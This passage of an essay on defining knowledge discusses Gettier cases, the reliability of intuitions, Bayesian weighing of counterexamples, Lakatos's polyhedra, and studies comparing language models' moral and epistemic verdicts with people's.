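| People | 7.62 | 4.47 | 3.15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, before fine-tuning | 5.59 | 5.35 | 0.24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after | 8.15 | 6.55 | 1.60 |
| Mistral 7B, before | 3.61 | 3.55 | 0.06 |
| Mistral 7B, after | 8.06 | 6.39 | 1.67 |
| Gemma 2 9B, before | 4.76 | 4.25 | 0.51 |
| Gemma 2 9B, after | 9.92 | 6.09 | 3.83 |

A larger Gemma model had a gap of 6.07 after fine-tuning, almost twice the human gap. Raimondi and colleagues think their results fit earlier findings that models often amplify human biases, but the Llama and Mistral models in the table had gaps only about half as large as the human one. The human figures are also uncertain because they come from 22 people who rated 20 of the scenarios.

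### Famous cases and altered ones

A famous case may appear many times in a model's training data, along with the verdict philosophers give on it. If the model gives the same verdict, it may be judging the case or repeating its training data.

Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, compared how people and language models judge 30 moral scenarios from published studies. They also wrote a second version of each scenario, changing its meaning by altering a few words or sometimes a single letter. A sample of 374 Americans rated either the originals or the altered versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four models rated both versions, with ten runs per query: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Centaur, a version of Llama trained on about ten million answers from psychology experiments.

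The models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 to 0.99 on the original versions, but at only 0.46 to 0.64 on the altered ones. People's ratings changed by 2.20 points on average, while GPT-4o-mini's changed by only 0.42.

| Original → altered | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him → to shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Campaigning to free wrongfully convicted prisoners → rightfully convicted ones | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
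| Setting traps to kill stray cats → rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |

The near-perfect match on the original scenarios is weaker evidence than it looks, because people's average rating for every one was either below −1.9 or above 2.3. A model that could only tell good deeds from bad ones would have scored very well. The altered scenarios are a harder test because many of their ratings fall in between. All four models are now old, and current ones may well distinguish "shaming" from "shaving". But the experiment shows why agreement with people on published cases is poor evidence of agreement on new ones.

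Liu and colleagues argue that memorisation is not a serious problem for their results. Their models usually recognised the classic studies but still failed to reproduce them, and performed worst on the best-known economic games. This is a good reply if the aim is to reproduce a whole distribution of answers, but it is less reassuring about a single verdict. If the training data include the verdict that Smith lacks knowledge in Gettier's ten-coins case, a model can answer correctly by repeating it.

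None of these experiments used Gettier cases. A useful test would pair each famous story with a near copy that calls for the opposite verdict. For example, Wanda could read 4:15 from a station clock that stopped two days ago but was repaired and reset this morning. She knows the time in this version, so a model that answered otherwise would probably be responding to the familiar story about a stopped clock.

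### Wording and order

A good judge should ignore changes of wording that preserve meaning and respond to those that alter it. Liu and colleagues tested the first of these abilities. Their main score moved by at most 8.8 percentage points when they paraphrased the instructions, and by at most 5.2 when they paraphrased and anonymised the tasks. Changing the description of who was supposed to be answering made differences of more than 32 points. Stability under paraphrase shows little by itself, however, because GPT-4o-mini's answers about the beard were also stable.

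The same caution applies to the order of answer options. GPT-3, an earlier model, gave different answers about its politics depending on whether the left-wing or right-wing options came first. Almeida and colleagues found no such effect in GPT-4, but its answer was "moderate" every time, and a model that always gives the same answer will show no order effect.

Other changes do shift verdicts. According to *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), models judge blame differently when the same conflict is told from another point of view. They also blame narrators more when the narrators criticise themselves, and tend to do the same when narrators try to justify themselves. Some of these shifts may be reasonable, because a narrator who admits to a pattern of bad behaviour has given the reader new evidence. A change in point of view adds no such admission, so it is a simpler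 way for a model that writes cases to sway a model that judges them.

### What a model's verdict is evidence of

A model's verdict can be used to forecast what people would say. *llms as behavioral study participants* (2025), a post on a statistics blog, objects that researchers would still have to collect enough human answers to check the forecasts. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) points out that there is also little agreement on what would count as a successful check. After checking the forecasts, researchers can combine the human and model answers, but *Validating language models as study participants* reports that this has increased the effective sample size by at most about 15%. At that rate, 100 people plus any number of model answers would be about as informative as 115 people.

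This objection is stronger for research than for training. A researcher wants to learn something new about people, whereas a developer could ask people about a random sample of cases and rely on the model for the rest. But the developer would have to keep sampling new cases, because the model writing them would change its stories as it learned, and Schröder's results show how quickly agreement can disappear.

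A model's verdict might instead summarise how people use a word, since its training text contains "know" in far more contexts than any philosopher has read. The verdict could do this even if it did not predict the results of a survey. *Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025) similarly describes models as mainly retrospective systems whose outputs reflect the views in their training text. But this text includes philosophy papers, so a verdict on Gettier's case may reflect what philosophers have written about knowledge instead of how people use the word.

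Raimondi and colleagues found that models showed almost no difference between harmful and helpful side effects before fine-tuning, even though they had already learned from ordinary human writing. The difference appeared only after developers trained them to give answers that people prefer. Raimondi and colleagues suggest that the pattern was already latent and that fine-tuning brought it out. It may also be that the earlier models weren't answering the question, since Mistral's averages of 3.61 and 3.55 are what one might expect from a system that picks numbers without regard to the story. Control questions with obvious answers would help to settle this.

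*Philosophical Significance of Artificial Intuitions* argues that a model's verdicts need not match people's. People misunderstand stories and react to irrelevant details, so a model that avoided both errors might be a better source of evidence. The paper tests this with cases about free will in a deterministic universe. The models' answers showed a better understanding of determinism than those of human participants, but were still highly sensitive to framing and question order. The paper concludes that models are not yet reliable enough for this role.

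Models' advantage in comprehension is useful, since some of Hall's participants said that people knew things that were false. We can test whether a model has understood a story by asking what happens in it, but its verdict is as hard to check as a philosopher's. If it disagreed with nearly everyone, it might be right about something that people miss, or it might be using a slightly different concept. To show that it is using the same concept, it seems that a model must agree with people on clear cases, even if we then trust it over them on harder ones.

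### Which people to compare with

Experimental philosophers usually study laypeople, as Sytsma, Reuter and Willemsen explain in *Experimental Philosophy*. This makes sense if a definition is meant to capture an ordinary concept. Those who think philosophical training improves judgement would compare models with philosophers instead.

The choice of standard can decide whether a model passes. In the consent study, people thought that someone who could have considered a decision carefully but didn't had still given valid consent, and they rated it at least as highly as consent from someone who had thought it through. The models rated the less considered consent lower. This fails by the standard of ordinary opinion, but it is closer to the usual view among philosophers and lawyers that consent has to be autonomous. Almeida and colleagues considered the idea that models resemble experts more than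 laypeople but did not test it, partly because it is unclear whether anyone is an expert in moral reasoning.

Laypeople also differ from group to group. Nicole Meister, a graduate student quoted by Stanford University (2025), says that models can "misportray and flatten a lot of groups". Her team got better results by showing a model how a group had answered a related question. This method again requires human data, and it worked better for opinions than for preferences.

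Cases about reference, meaning what a name picks out, show how hard it can be to choose a target for a model's answers. The philosopher Saul Kripke imagined that Gödel had stolen his famous proof from a man called Schmidt. Suppose that all someone knows about Gödel is that he proved the theorem. When she says "Gödel", is she talking about the thief or about Schmidt? English speakers in the United States and Chinese speakers in China tend to answer differently. *What is in a name* (2019) reports that the difference is already present at age seven, so later education cannot explain it. A model that always gave one answer would agree with most people in one group and disagree with many in the other, and a target averaged over both groups might not match either group's answers.

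## When a definition can be kept in spite of a counterexample

People and language models sometimes misjudge cases, so a definition may be correct even though a case seems to refute it. Weatherson points out that philosophers don't treat apparent counterexamples consistently. Those who work on knowledge usually drop a definition as soon as they find one. Utilitarians, who think the right action is whichever does the most good, are more likely to keep theirs. When critics describe a case in which doing the most good would mean punishing an innocent person, utilitarians usually admit that the punishment seems wrong, but say that in this rare case it isn't.

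### One exception and the assumptions around it

The argument for dropping the definition comes from logic. Popper, in *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems*, based his philosophy of science on an asymmetry between proving general claims and refuting them. A single white raven refutes the claim that all ravens are black, which no number of black ravens can prove.

Popper admitted that people can always avoid a refutation by adding a hypothesis, changing a definition, or refusing to accept the observation. In *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959), he says that nobody can ever conclusively disprove a scientific theory, because its defenders can say that the experiment is unreliable or that the conflict is only apparent. Newton's defenders made both claims against Einstein. Popper responded by proposing a rule of scientific method against protecting theories in these ways.

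The physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. Quine raised a related difficulty, that a theory makes predictions only in combination with other assumptions. Mizrahi (2015), in *Don't Believe the Hype*, gives the example of Copernicus. If the Earth goes round the sun, the stars should seem to shift slightly over the year. Astronomers saw no shift, and Copernicus's opponents concluded that he was wrong. But they had assumed that the stars were close enough for the shift to be visible to the naked eye. With T for the theory, A for the assumption and P for the prediction, the observation supports only this argument:

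If T and A, then P. Not P. Therefore, not T or not A.

Logic does not determine whether to give up T or A. The same is true of philosophical definitions. A critic needs several assumptions to conclude that a definition is false because people's judgments conflict with it, and anyone who wants to keep the definition can deny one of those assumptions.

| What the critic assumes | How to keep the definition | Example |
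|---|---|---|
| The case is possible | Deny the possibility | No machine could duplicate a person |
| The case meets the definition's conditions | Deny that it does | Nobody can be justified in believing something false, so Smith was not justified |
| People's verdict is correct | Deny the verdict | Punishing the innocent person is right, though it seems wrong |
| The verdict is about the concept, not about what would be odd to say | Explain the verdict by how people talk | Scratching your head is voluntary, though nobody would bother to mention it |
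| The definition is meant to cover the case | Restrict the definition | The definition covers only typical knowledge |
| The critic and the definition use the same concept | Split the concept | "Know" has a loose sense and a strict one |

Mizrahi challenges the third assumption. He argues that philosophers have no good reason to think that judging imaginary cases is a reliable way to find out what knowledge is. Galileo had to convince people that his telescope was trustworthy before the moons of Jupiter could count against the old astronomy. Mizrahi thinks philosophers must likewise show that their method is reliable, and that until they do, they may conclude from a counterexample only that either the definition is false or the method is unreliable.

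The challenge needs restating because Mizrahi writes Gettier's second premise as the claim that Smith does not know. If Smith has a justified true belief but does not know, the definition is false whether or not people's judgement is reliable. Reliability matters only if we infer that Smith does not know from the fact that people say so.

Saul Kripke thought there could hardly be better evidence for anything than its seeming true on reflection. Mizrahi replies that even the best available method may be bad. He adds that philosophers who claim to be expert judges still have to show that their expertise makes them reliable, and he cites research in which experts' decisions were often no more accurate than other people's. Weatherson describes a related dispute, in which Robert Cummins objects that we can't check intuitions the way we can check a telescope, and Ernest Sosa replies that we can't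 check perception as a whole either. Weatherson adds that we can at least check sight against touch, but that it is hard to divide intuitions into kinds that we could check against one another.

Mizrahi is right that a verdict against a definition is not conclusive, but neither are observations in astronomy, and it doesn't follow that the two alternatives are equally likely. Philosophers also don't have to defend the whole method before they can trust one verdict. Hawke and Schoonen, for example, defended the verdict on the hospital story by dividing it into two ordinary judgements.

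### Explaining a verdict away or splitting the concept

Denying a verdict is more convincing if we can explain why people get it wrong. Weatherson's example is Gilbert Ryle's claim that ordinary acts like scratching one's head are neither voluntary nor involuntary. Paul Grice explained that people call an action voluntary only when they have some reason to raise the matter, usually because the action is suspect. Saying that someone scratched his head voluntarily is therefore odd but still true. Grice's explanation uses general facts about conversation that we have reason to accept anyway.

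Gettier's verdict is hard to explain in the same way. If a doctor looking for tremors asks whether you meant to scratch your head, "yes" is a natural answer, because the doctor has a reason to ask. If Grice's explanation also worked for Smith, "yes" should sound better when someone asks directly whether he knows. But in Machery and colleagues' experiments, more people denied knowledge when they were asked to distinguish knowing from only feeling that one knows.

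Splitting a concept in two lets both sides be right, but a few unusual verdicts are poor evidence that someone has a separate concept. A great many would be better evidence. Weatherson gives the example of people who once said that whales were fish. They were mistaken, and if we said instead that they had a different concept of fish that included whales, we could excuse any mistake in the same way. He also uses Cummins's example of a child who says it isn't fair for girls to get as much as boys. We suspect the child's politics rather than his understanding of the word. But if he said it was fair that dreams are purple, Weatherson adds, we would suspect that he doesn't know what "fair" means.

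### Polyhedra and monsters

Mathematicians have used most of these defences too. Lakatos (1963), in *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, retells the history of a formula about polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces, as an argument between pupils in an imaginary classroom. If V is the number of corners, E the number of edges and F the number of faces, the formula is:

V − E + F = 2

A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. The formula also works for pyramids and prisms, but then the pupils think of stranger solids for which it fails.

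| Solid | V − E + F | How a defender kept the formula |
|---|---|---|
| A cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside | 16 − 24 + 12 = 4 | This is two polyhedra, one inside the other |
| Two triangular pyramids joined along an edge | 6 − 11 + 8 = 3 | Only two faces may meet at an edge |
| The "urchin", a spiky solid whose faces are 12 five-pointed stars | 12 − 30 + 12 = −6 | The edges of a face may meet only at its corners |
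| A picture frame | 0 | Through any point, some plane must cut a polyhedron in a single piece |

Lakatos calls this monster-barring. Each time someone finds a counterexample, the defender changes the definition of a polyhedron to exclude it and insists that this is what the word always meant. One pupil sarcastically suggests defining a polyhedron as a solid for which the formula holds. That would end the argument, but we would no longer learn anything about solids from the formula. A philosopher could do the same by defining knowledge as justified true belief that isn't a Gettier case.

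Another pupil admits that the exceptions are genuine polyhedra and lists them in the theorem. But nobody can be sure that such a list is complete. In 1813 the mathematician Lhuilier, who had noticed the hollow cube, seems to have thought that he had found every exception, but Hessel discovered the joined pyramids about twenty years later. It is safer to restrict the formula to convex solids, which have no dents or holes, but this leaves out many solids for which the formula holds.

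The teacher in Lakatos's dialogue prefers a repair based on a proof by Augustin-Louis Cauchy. Imagine that the solid is hollow and made of rubber. Cut out one face and stretch the rest flat. Divide the flat network into triangles and remove them one at a time, in an order that keeps V − E + F the same, until only one is left. For a single triangle, V − E + F is 3 − 3 + 1 = 1, and putting back the missing face makes 2. The proof fails for the picture frame because the frame won't stretch flat after a face is removed. The teacher therefore restricts the formula to solids that can be stretched flat in this way.

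The new condition also excludes the hollow cube, although it doesn't mention hollows or tunnels. It keeps many dented solids that the restriction to convex solids ruled out. Unlike the monster-barring definitions, it explains why the formula fails for some solids.

Philosophers rarely have a proof to consult when they repair a definition, but they can still check whether a new condition explains the counterexample and also gets other cases right. The requirement that knowledge not be inferred from anything false explains what is wrong with Smith's belief, but it fails when James looks at a robot dog, because he doesn't infer anything.

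### Weatherson's defence of the old definition

Weatherson accepts that Smith seems not to know, but he thinks this may be one of the occasions when a good theory should correct us. He judges a definition by four tests:

- **Fit with verdicts.** Hostile verdicts count against a definition, but they count less if they are weak, if the case is obscure or fantastic, or if we can explain the mistake.
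- **Acceptable consequences.** It would be a bad definition of a good decision if the best choice depended on how someone happened to describe the options, even if it matched people's verdicts well.
- **Theoretical importance.** A definition should pick out an important category and use important categories to do it. This is why biologists don't count whales as fish.
- **Simplicity.** Short definitions are better than long ones.

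The definition of knowledge as justified true belief does badly on the first test, but Weatherson thinks it may do better than its rivals on the others. He combines this with David Lewis's theory of meaning. On that theory, a word refers to the property that best balances fit with people's use of the word against naturalness, which is roughly how far the property groups things that really belong together. If no other natural property fits people's use of "know" better, the word might refer to justified true belief even though people deny that Smith knows.

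This defence works only if the definition agrees with most verdicts about cases, picks out something natural, and has no rival that does much better overall. A definition on which everyone knows every truth, for example, would be simple but absurd, because it fails the first condition. Weatherson says it is possible, though perhaps not likely, that the theory that knowledge is justified true belief is good enough to outweigh the verdicts about Gettier cases.

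Peter Klein suggested to Weatherson that Gettier's cases show that justified true belief is *not* a natural category. Some justified true beliefs have a justification connected with their truth, while others just happen to be true, so grouping them together looks arbitrary. Weatherson finds this objection compelling, at least at first sight, and thinks philosophers ought to use counterexamples this way. On this approach, Smith's case matters because it reveals a flaw in the category, and not merely because people say that he doesn't know.

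Weatherson treats the long failure to improve on the old definition of knowledge as a sign that no more natural property is available. But he also allows that knowledge could be natural without being a combination of simpler conditions. If it is, we would expect the same long failure, and we should stop trying to define knowledge rather than return to the old definition.

### Fitting definitions to faulty verdicts

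Williamson (2023), in *Overfitting and Degrees of Freedom*, also worries that philosophers give up theories too quickly. If scientists permanently discarded every theory that conflicted with one reported observation, a single faulty observation could make them lose a true theory. Philosophers do expect others to share a verdict before they rely on it, which protects them from one person's slip but not from mistakes that everybody makes.

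Williamson thinks such mistakes come from heuristics, quick rules of judgement that usually work. One of them, which he summarises in *Contributions to Symposium on Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy*, is to ignore small differences. This helps us keep track of a changing world, but it also makes it seem obvious that losing one hair never makes anyone bald. If that were true, a man with a full head of hair could lose all of it, one hair at a time, and still not be bald. Asking more people would not reveal the mistake, since they would all use the same rule.

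If philosophers test a definition on 60 cases, and each verdict independently has a 5% chance of being wrong, there is about a 95% chance that at least one is wrong. A definition that fits all 60 verdicts therefore probably fits at least one wrong verdict. Scientists call a similar fault overfitting. Given n measurements taken at different points, they can always find a curve with n adjustable numbers that passes through all of them. If one measurement is wrong, the curve still passes through it, so it predicts the next measurement badly and has to be replaced with an even more complicated curve to fit that one too. A straight line that misses some of the points may predict better, and it makes the bad measurement easier to spot.

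Williamson sees the same pattern in definitions of knowledge. Philosophers add a condition with "and" when a definition is too broad and an alternative with "or" when it is too narrow, and the definitions become more complicated without reaching a final form.

The comparison with curves is imperfect. Philosophers can't usually count the adjustable parts of a definition, as Williamson concedes, and some complications are worthwhile. He praises Kripke for adding possible worlds to the formal theory of "possibly" and "necessarily". Kit Fine, whose theory of meaning Williamson criticises, replies that a new component need not make a theory more flexible if reality fixes its value, as it fixes the speed of light. Williamson answers that people who don't know the value can still adjust it to suit their data. This seems right, but it means we can't detect overfitting from a definition's length alone.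 We also have to test the definition on new cases.

Williamson also rejects the definition of knowledge as justified true belief, although his warning might seem to support it. He thinks anyone who dismisses Gettier's verdict as the product of a heuristic must identify the heuristic, find independent evidence that people use it, show that it produces the verdict, and explain why "know" nevertheless refers to justified true belief. He knows of no promising attempt to do any of this.

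Williamson also has objections that don't rely on the verdict about Smith. We say that animals and small children know where things are, though it seems out of place to ask whether their beliefs are justified. The definition also makes knowledge a strange category. If Smith is justified in believing, falsely, that Jones owns a Ford, then he is also justified in believing that either Jones owns a Ford or P, where P is any truth, and this second proposition is true. Williamson shows that in simple formal models, the propositions a person knows on this definition are exactly those that join a truth to a justified belief in this way. He suspects that no correct definition of knowledge exists, and so that philosophers' haste hasn't made them miss one.

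### How much a hostile verdict should count

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives a way to weigh a definition against a verdict. Let T mean that the definition is true and H that people give a hostile verdict on some case. Then:

P(T given H) = P(T) × P(H if T) / [P(T) × P(H if T) + P(not T) × P(H if not T)]

Suppose a definition is simple and has worked well so far, so we give it a probability of 0.7. If it is true, there is a 0.1 chance that people will mistakenly give a verdict against it. If it is false, the chance of a verdict against it is 0.8 (not 1, because even a false definition gets many cases right). Out of 1,000 such definitions, 700 would be true, and 70 of those would receive a verdict against them. The other 300 would be false, and 240 of those would receive one. So 70 of the 310 definitions with verdicts against them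 would be true, and the probability falls from 0.7 to about 0.23.

The result depends heavily on how often people reject a true definition by mistake.

| Chance of a hostile verdict if the definition is true | Probability of the definition after the verdict |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 0.05 | 0.13 |
| 0.10 | 0.23 |
| 0.20 | 0.37 |
| 0.40 | 0.54 |
| 0.80 | 0.70 |

In the last row, the verdict is equally likely whether the definition is true or false, so it is not evidence either way. The definition remains more likely true than false if the chance of a mistake is above about 0.34. An explanation like Grice's can therefore save a definition by showing that people would probably give the verdict against it even if it were true. Weatherson's arguments about simplicity mainly support a high starting probability, while Klein's and Williamson's objections lower it. If we start from 0.3 instead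 of 0.7, the same verdict lowers the definition's probability to 0.05.

These figures assume that the critic chose the case without knowing what people would say about it. If she tries 200 cases and reports only a verdict against the definition, the evidence is much weaker. Even with an error rate of 0.01, 200 independent verdicts on a true definition have an 87% chance of including at least one mistake. Suppose a search of that length would almost certainly turn up a verdict against a false definition. Learning only that the search found one then lowers the probability that the definition is true from 0.7 to about 0.67. The critic can get much stronger evidence by taking the case she found to new judges, provided that they wouldn't make the same mistake.

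Suppose that ten judges all give verdicts against the definition. If their errors are independent, each verdict divides the odds that the definition is right by eight, and ten verdicts reduce its probability to about two in a billion. But if the judges share one bias, so that they are always right or wrong together, ten verdicts provide no more evidence than one, and the probability stays at 0.23. This could happen if the judges were ten copies of the same language model, or ten people misled by the same unflattering description.

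Even a small chance of a shared bias limits how much agreement among judges can prove. If there is a 5% chance that everyone would give verdicts against the definition even if it were true, no number of these verdicts can lower its probability below about 0.10. By contrast, one more verdict against it from a judge whose errors are independent would lower its probability from 0.23 to below 0.04.

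## What a definition gains by surviving every counterexample tried

Roderick Chisholm published his version of the justified-true-belief definition in 1957, and Gettier refuted it in 1963. Cases that could have refuted it already existed, some of them for centuries. Besides Dharmottara's mirage and Russell's stopped clock, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes one from Peter of Mantua, a fourteenth-century Italian philosopher. Plato is running beside you, but you mistake him for Socrates, so you firmly believe that Socrates is running. Socrates is in fact running, but in Rome. Chisholm's definition lasted six years because nobody had tested it against a case like this.

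Popper thought that no number of successes could prove a general claim. He called what a theory gains by passing tests "corroboration," and thought it depended more on how severe the tests were than on how many there were. He meant it as a report on the theory's past performance, not as a probability that the theory is true.

### Three hundred cases without a failure

Statisticians have a rule for interpreting a run of tests without a failure. Suppose a definition gets a fraction p of cases wrong, and a critic tests it on n cases drawn independently and at random. The chance that it gets all of them right is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that the result leaves open at 95% confidence, we set this chance to 0.05:

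(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 300 cases without a failure, the limit is about 1%, because a definition that failed more often than that would have less than a 5% chance of passing all 300.

A definition is supposed to have no exceptions, but the limit the rule gives never reaches zero. Suppose one in 10,000 justified beliefs is true only by luck, as Smith's was. A random sample of 300 justified beliefs would include none of these about 97% of the time, so the old definition of knowledge would almost certainly pass. A critic would need a sample of about 30,000 for a 95% chance of finding at least one Gettier case.

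Philosophers don't draw their cases at random. Nobody has a list of possible cases to draw from, and since anyone can vary a story endlessly, it is unclear what "1% of possible cases" would mean. Their cases aren't independent either. Three hundred stories about stopped clocks, slow watches and outdated calendars test a definition in much the same way. But a critic who deliberately looks for counterexamples can do far better than chance, as Gettier did with only two cases.

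What matters is how likely the critics were to find a counterexample if there was one. Call this chance s. If we start by giving a definition a probability of 0.3, and assume that a correct definition always survives, then:

P(correct, given that it survived) = 0.3 / [0.3 + 0.7 × (1 − s)]

| Chance of finding a counterexample to a false definition (s) | Probability of the definition after it survives |
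|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 0.50 | 0.46 |
| 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 |

A thorough search that found no counterexample would be strong evidence for a definition, but we rarely know how thorough a search has been. Even a large number of critics may all miss the same case if they have read the same books and learned the same examples.

### Sixty years of repairs

Michael Clark proposed one of the first repairs in 1963. He required a belief to be "fully grounded", meaning that the reasons for it are true, the reasons for those reasons are true, and so on. *An Oblique Epistemic Defence of Conceptual Analysis* recounts the reply that John Saunders and Narayan Champawat published a year later. Smith's honest friend Brown tells him that Jones has always owned a Ford, and Brown is right. The next day Jones sells the car, and an hour later he wins another Ford in a raffle. Smith still believes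 that Jones owns a Ford. His belief and his grounds for it are true, but he is right by luck.

The case of James and the robot dog is a counterexample to the condition that a belief must not rest on a false inference, so that condition also failed. Other philosophers tried replacing the justification condition, or adding one about what would have happened in other circumstances.

| Proposal | What knowledge requires, besides true belief | A case against it |
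|---|---|---|
| Causal theory (Alvin Goldman, 1967) | The fact causes the belief | Someone examines emeralds from many places and concludes that all emeralds are green. She seems to know this, but the general fact did not cause her belief. |
| Reliabilism | A reliable process produces the belief | Henry looks at the only real barn in a county full of convincing fakes. His eyesight is reliable, but he is right by luck. |
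| Sensitivity (Robert Nozick, 1981) | If the belief were false, the person would not hold it | George knows that he has hands. The condition implies that he doesn't know he isn't a handless victim of a deceiving demon. |
| Safety (Ernest Sosa, 1999) | The belief is true in all nearby possible worlds where the person holds it | A guest gets correct directions to a party, but would have got wrong ones if he had worn the costume he nearly chose. He seems to know where the party is. |

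Goldman tried to deal with cases like the emeralds by counting logical inferences as links in the causal chain. Gilbert Harman objected that this lets in too much, because any two facts are logically connected through the statement that both of them hold.

Saul Kripke found a stranger problem for sensitivity. Suppose all the fake barns are green and all the real ones are red. If there were no red barn in front of Henry, he would not believe he was seeing one, so his belief that he sees a red barn passes the test. His belief that he sees a barn may fail it, because if there were no real barn there, he might be looking at a green fake and still believe he was seeing a barn. The definition would then imply that Henry knows there is a red barn in front of him but doesn't know there is a barn.

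Some of these refutations may be mistaken. The case against reliabilism depends on the verdict that Henry doesn't know. Sosa, who later defined knowledge as belief that is true because of the believer's skill, decided that Henry does know. Gerald, in the study by Hall and colleagues, was in much the same position as Henry. He picked out a real building among fakes, and participants split evenly over whether he knew.

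Safety may have the opposite problem of being too hard to refute. A defender can always reply that the world in which the guest wears the other costume does not count as "nearby". Williamson accepts that knowledge requires safety, but says that we may have to decide whether someone knows before we can tell whether the belief is safe. He does not offer safety as part of a definition. If someone did, and judged safety this way, no case could count against the definition, so its survival would not be evidence for it.

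Philosophers have kept trying to define knowledge. In *Defining Knowledge*, Hetherington (2022) describes a field that increasingly relies on conditions like Nozick's, which concern what would or could have happened.

### Zagzebski's recipe

By the 1990s, some philosophers doubted that these repairs were leading anywhere. Linda Zagzebski (1994), in *The Inescapability of Gettier Problems*, gave a reason why most of them were bound to fail. Take any definition of knowledge as true belief plus some further condition J. J might be justification, reliability or something else, as long as it makes truth likely without guaranteeing it. Anyone can then write a counterexample in two steps:

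1. Describe someone whose belief meets J as fully as knowledge requires, but is false through bad luck. Such a case must be possible, because J does not guarantee truth.
2. Leave everything relevant to J as it was, and add a stroke of good luck that makes the belief true.

Zagzebski shows this with Alvin Plantinga's theory, which requires a person's faculties to be working properly in a suitable environment. Mary has good eyesight and often recognises her husband in his usual chair in the living room, in dim light, from fifteen feet away. One evening the man in the chair is her husband's brother, who looks very like him. She has good reason to think the brother is in Australia. Her eyes are working as well as usual, but her belief that her husband is in the living room is false. Now suppose her husband is sitting on the other side of the room, where she can't see him. Her belief is true and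 still meets Plantinga's condition, but she doesn't know that he is in the room.

Another popular repair required that no further evidence would undermine the belief. If "further evidence" includes everything there is to discover, the condition guarantees truth, and the recipe fails because it needs a false belief to start from. But if it includes only what the person could reasonably find out, the recipe works. Dr Jones concludes that a patient has virus X, because he has all the symptoms and a very high level of antibodies. In fact an unknown virus is causing the symptoms, and the antibodies are left over from an old infection, because the patient's body chemistry is unusual. The doctor's belief is so far false, and nothing she could reasonably find out would correct it. The second step makes it true by adding that the patient has just caught virus X, too recently for it to have had any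 effect.

Zagzebski sees three ways to avoid the problem. Philosophers could define justification so that it guarantees truth, but then the requirement that the belief be true would be redundant, and few philosophers think that only true beliefs can be justified. They could make the link between justification and truth so loose that a lucky success counts as knowledge. Or they could add a requirement to the definition that the belief not be true by luck.

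The last option sounds the most natural, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that some luck is harmless. A woman who wins an encyclopaedia in a raffle and reads it is lucky to have learned what it says, but she does know it. To exclude only harmful luck, we would have to say which luck is harmful. If the only answer is "the kind that prevents knowledge", the definition is circular.

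The recipe does not explain every failure in the table. A false belief can't be safe, because the actual world is one of the nearby worlds, and it can't be sensitive either. A fact that doesn't exist also can't cause a belief. The recipe therefore doesn't work against these conditions, and critics had to refute them in other ways.

If the recipe covers a definition, survival is almost no evidence for that definition, because we know how to write a counterexample before anyone has looked for one. The recipe also makes these counterexamples very easy to produce, so a language model that had learned its two steps could refute one definition after another without finding out anything new about knowledge.

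### Definitions that fit every case and explain nothing

Even if a definition had no counterexamples, including ones nobody has thought of, it might still be a bad answer to the question "What is knowledge?"

Quine's example supposes that every creature with a heart also has kidneys, and vice versa. The two descriptions then pick out exactly the same creatures, but having a heart is not the same thing as having kidneys. An imaginary case can show this, such as an animal that has a heart but gets rid of its waste without kidneys.

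Sometimes two descriptions fit exactly the same possible cases. In ordinary flat geometry, a triangle has three equal sides if and only if it has three equal angles. Someone who defined an equilateral triangle as one with three equal angles would never meet a counterexample, but would have given a consequence of being equilateral instead of saying what it is.

Plato raises the same problem in the *Euthyphro*. Euthyphro says that the pious is whatever all the gods love. Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. Euthyphro chooses the first answer. Socrates replies that Euthyphro has then mentioned something that happens to pious things, namely that the gods love them, without saying what makes them pious. This objection doesn't depend on finding a pious act that some god dislikes, so the definition could fail even if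 it were right about every act.

Modern philosophers face the same kind of question about Williamson's claim that a person knows something if and only if it is part of her total evidence. Someone might use this claim to define knowledge in terms of evidence. Williamson instead uses it to explain evidence in terms of knowledge, which he thinks is more basic. The two sides would agree about every case, so no case could show which is right.

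A definition can also fit every case by listing every exception. We could define knowledge as justified true belief except in Smith's case, James's case, Mary's case and so on. But we would not learn from such a list what the exceptions have in common, and if it included only cases people had already judged, it would not help us judge new ones.

### Why most concepts may resist definition

Michael Huemer (2022), in *Understanding Knowledge*, draws on Wittgenstein's view that we form a concept like knowledge by grouping together cases that strike us as similar, rather than by first learning a definition. *Wittgensteinian View of Concepts (The Failure of Analysis)* (2023), a podcast episode about Huemer's argument, quotes his view that our main access to a concept comes through "activating the dispositions that constitute our understanding", which means we find out what a concept covers by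 applying it to cases.

This would explain why philosophers usually trust their verdict on a case over a definition, and also why definitions fail. What counts as "knowing" depends on the countless occasions on which people have used that word, while "believing" and "justified" depend on other occasions. It would be a coincidence if some combination of belief and justification exactly matched knowledge. Mathematics is an exception, because mathematicians often introduce a concept by defining it.

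We may know little about the features we respond to. Huemer gives an example of this, though he uses it for a different purpose. When his friend Sue telephones, he recognises her voice at once, but if someone gave him a precise written description of her voice, he could not say whether it was accurate. We might be in the same position with a correct definition of knowledge. We might read it without recognising it as correct, and would then have to test it on cases, as we would any other definition.

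The long record of failed definitions does not show that Huemer's view, or Bishop's similar one, is right. Even if Huemer is right, philosophers may still be able to analyse concepts without definitions. David Chalmers defends one such method, which is to work out what a concept applies to in various possible situations, though he thinks its philosophical importance is limited.

None of this rules out a definition that is nearly right. A post on Econlib about Huemer's work asks what is wrong with treating justified true belief as a helpful description of knowledge. We would probably call a floating antigravity platform a table, but almost everything we call a table has something holding it up. Random samples are very good evidence for claims about almost all cases. If we took 300 random examples of what people call knowledge and found that all of them were justified true beliefs, we could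 be fairly confident that exceptions made up no more than about 1% of cases, but we would have very little evidence that there were none.

### What failed definitions teach

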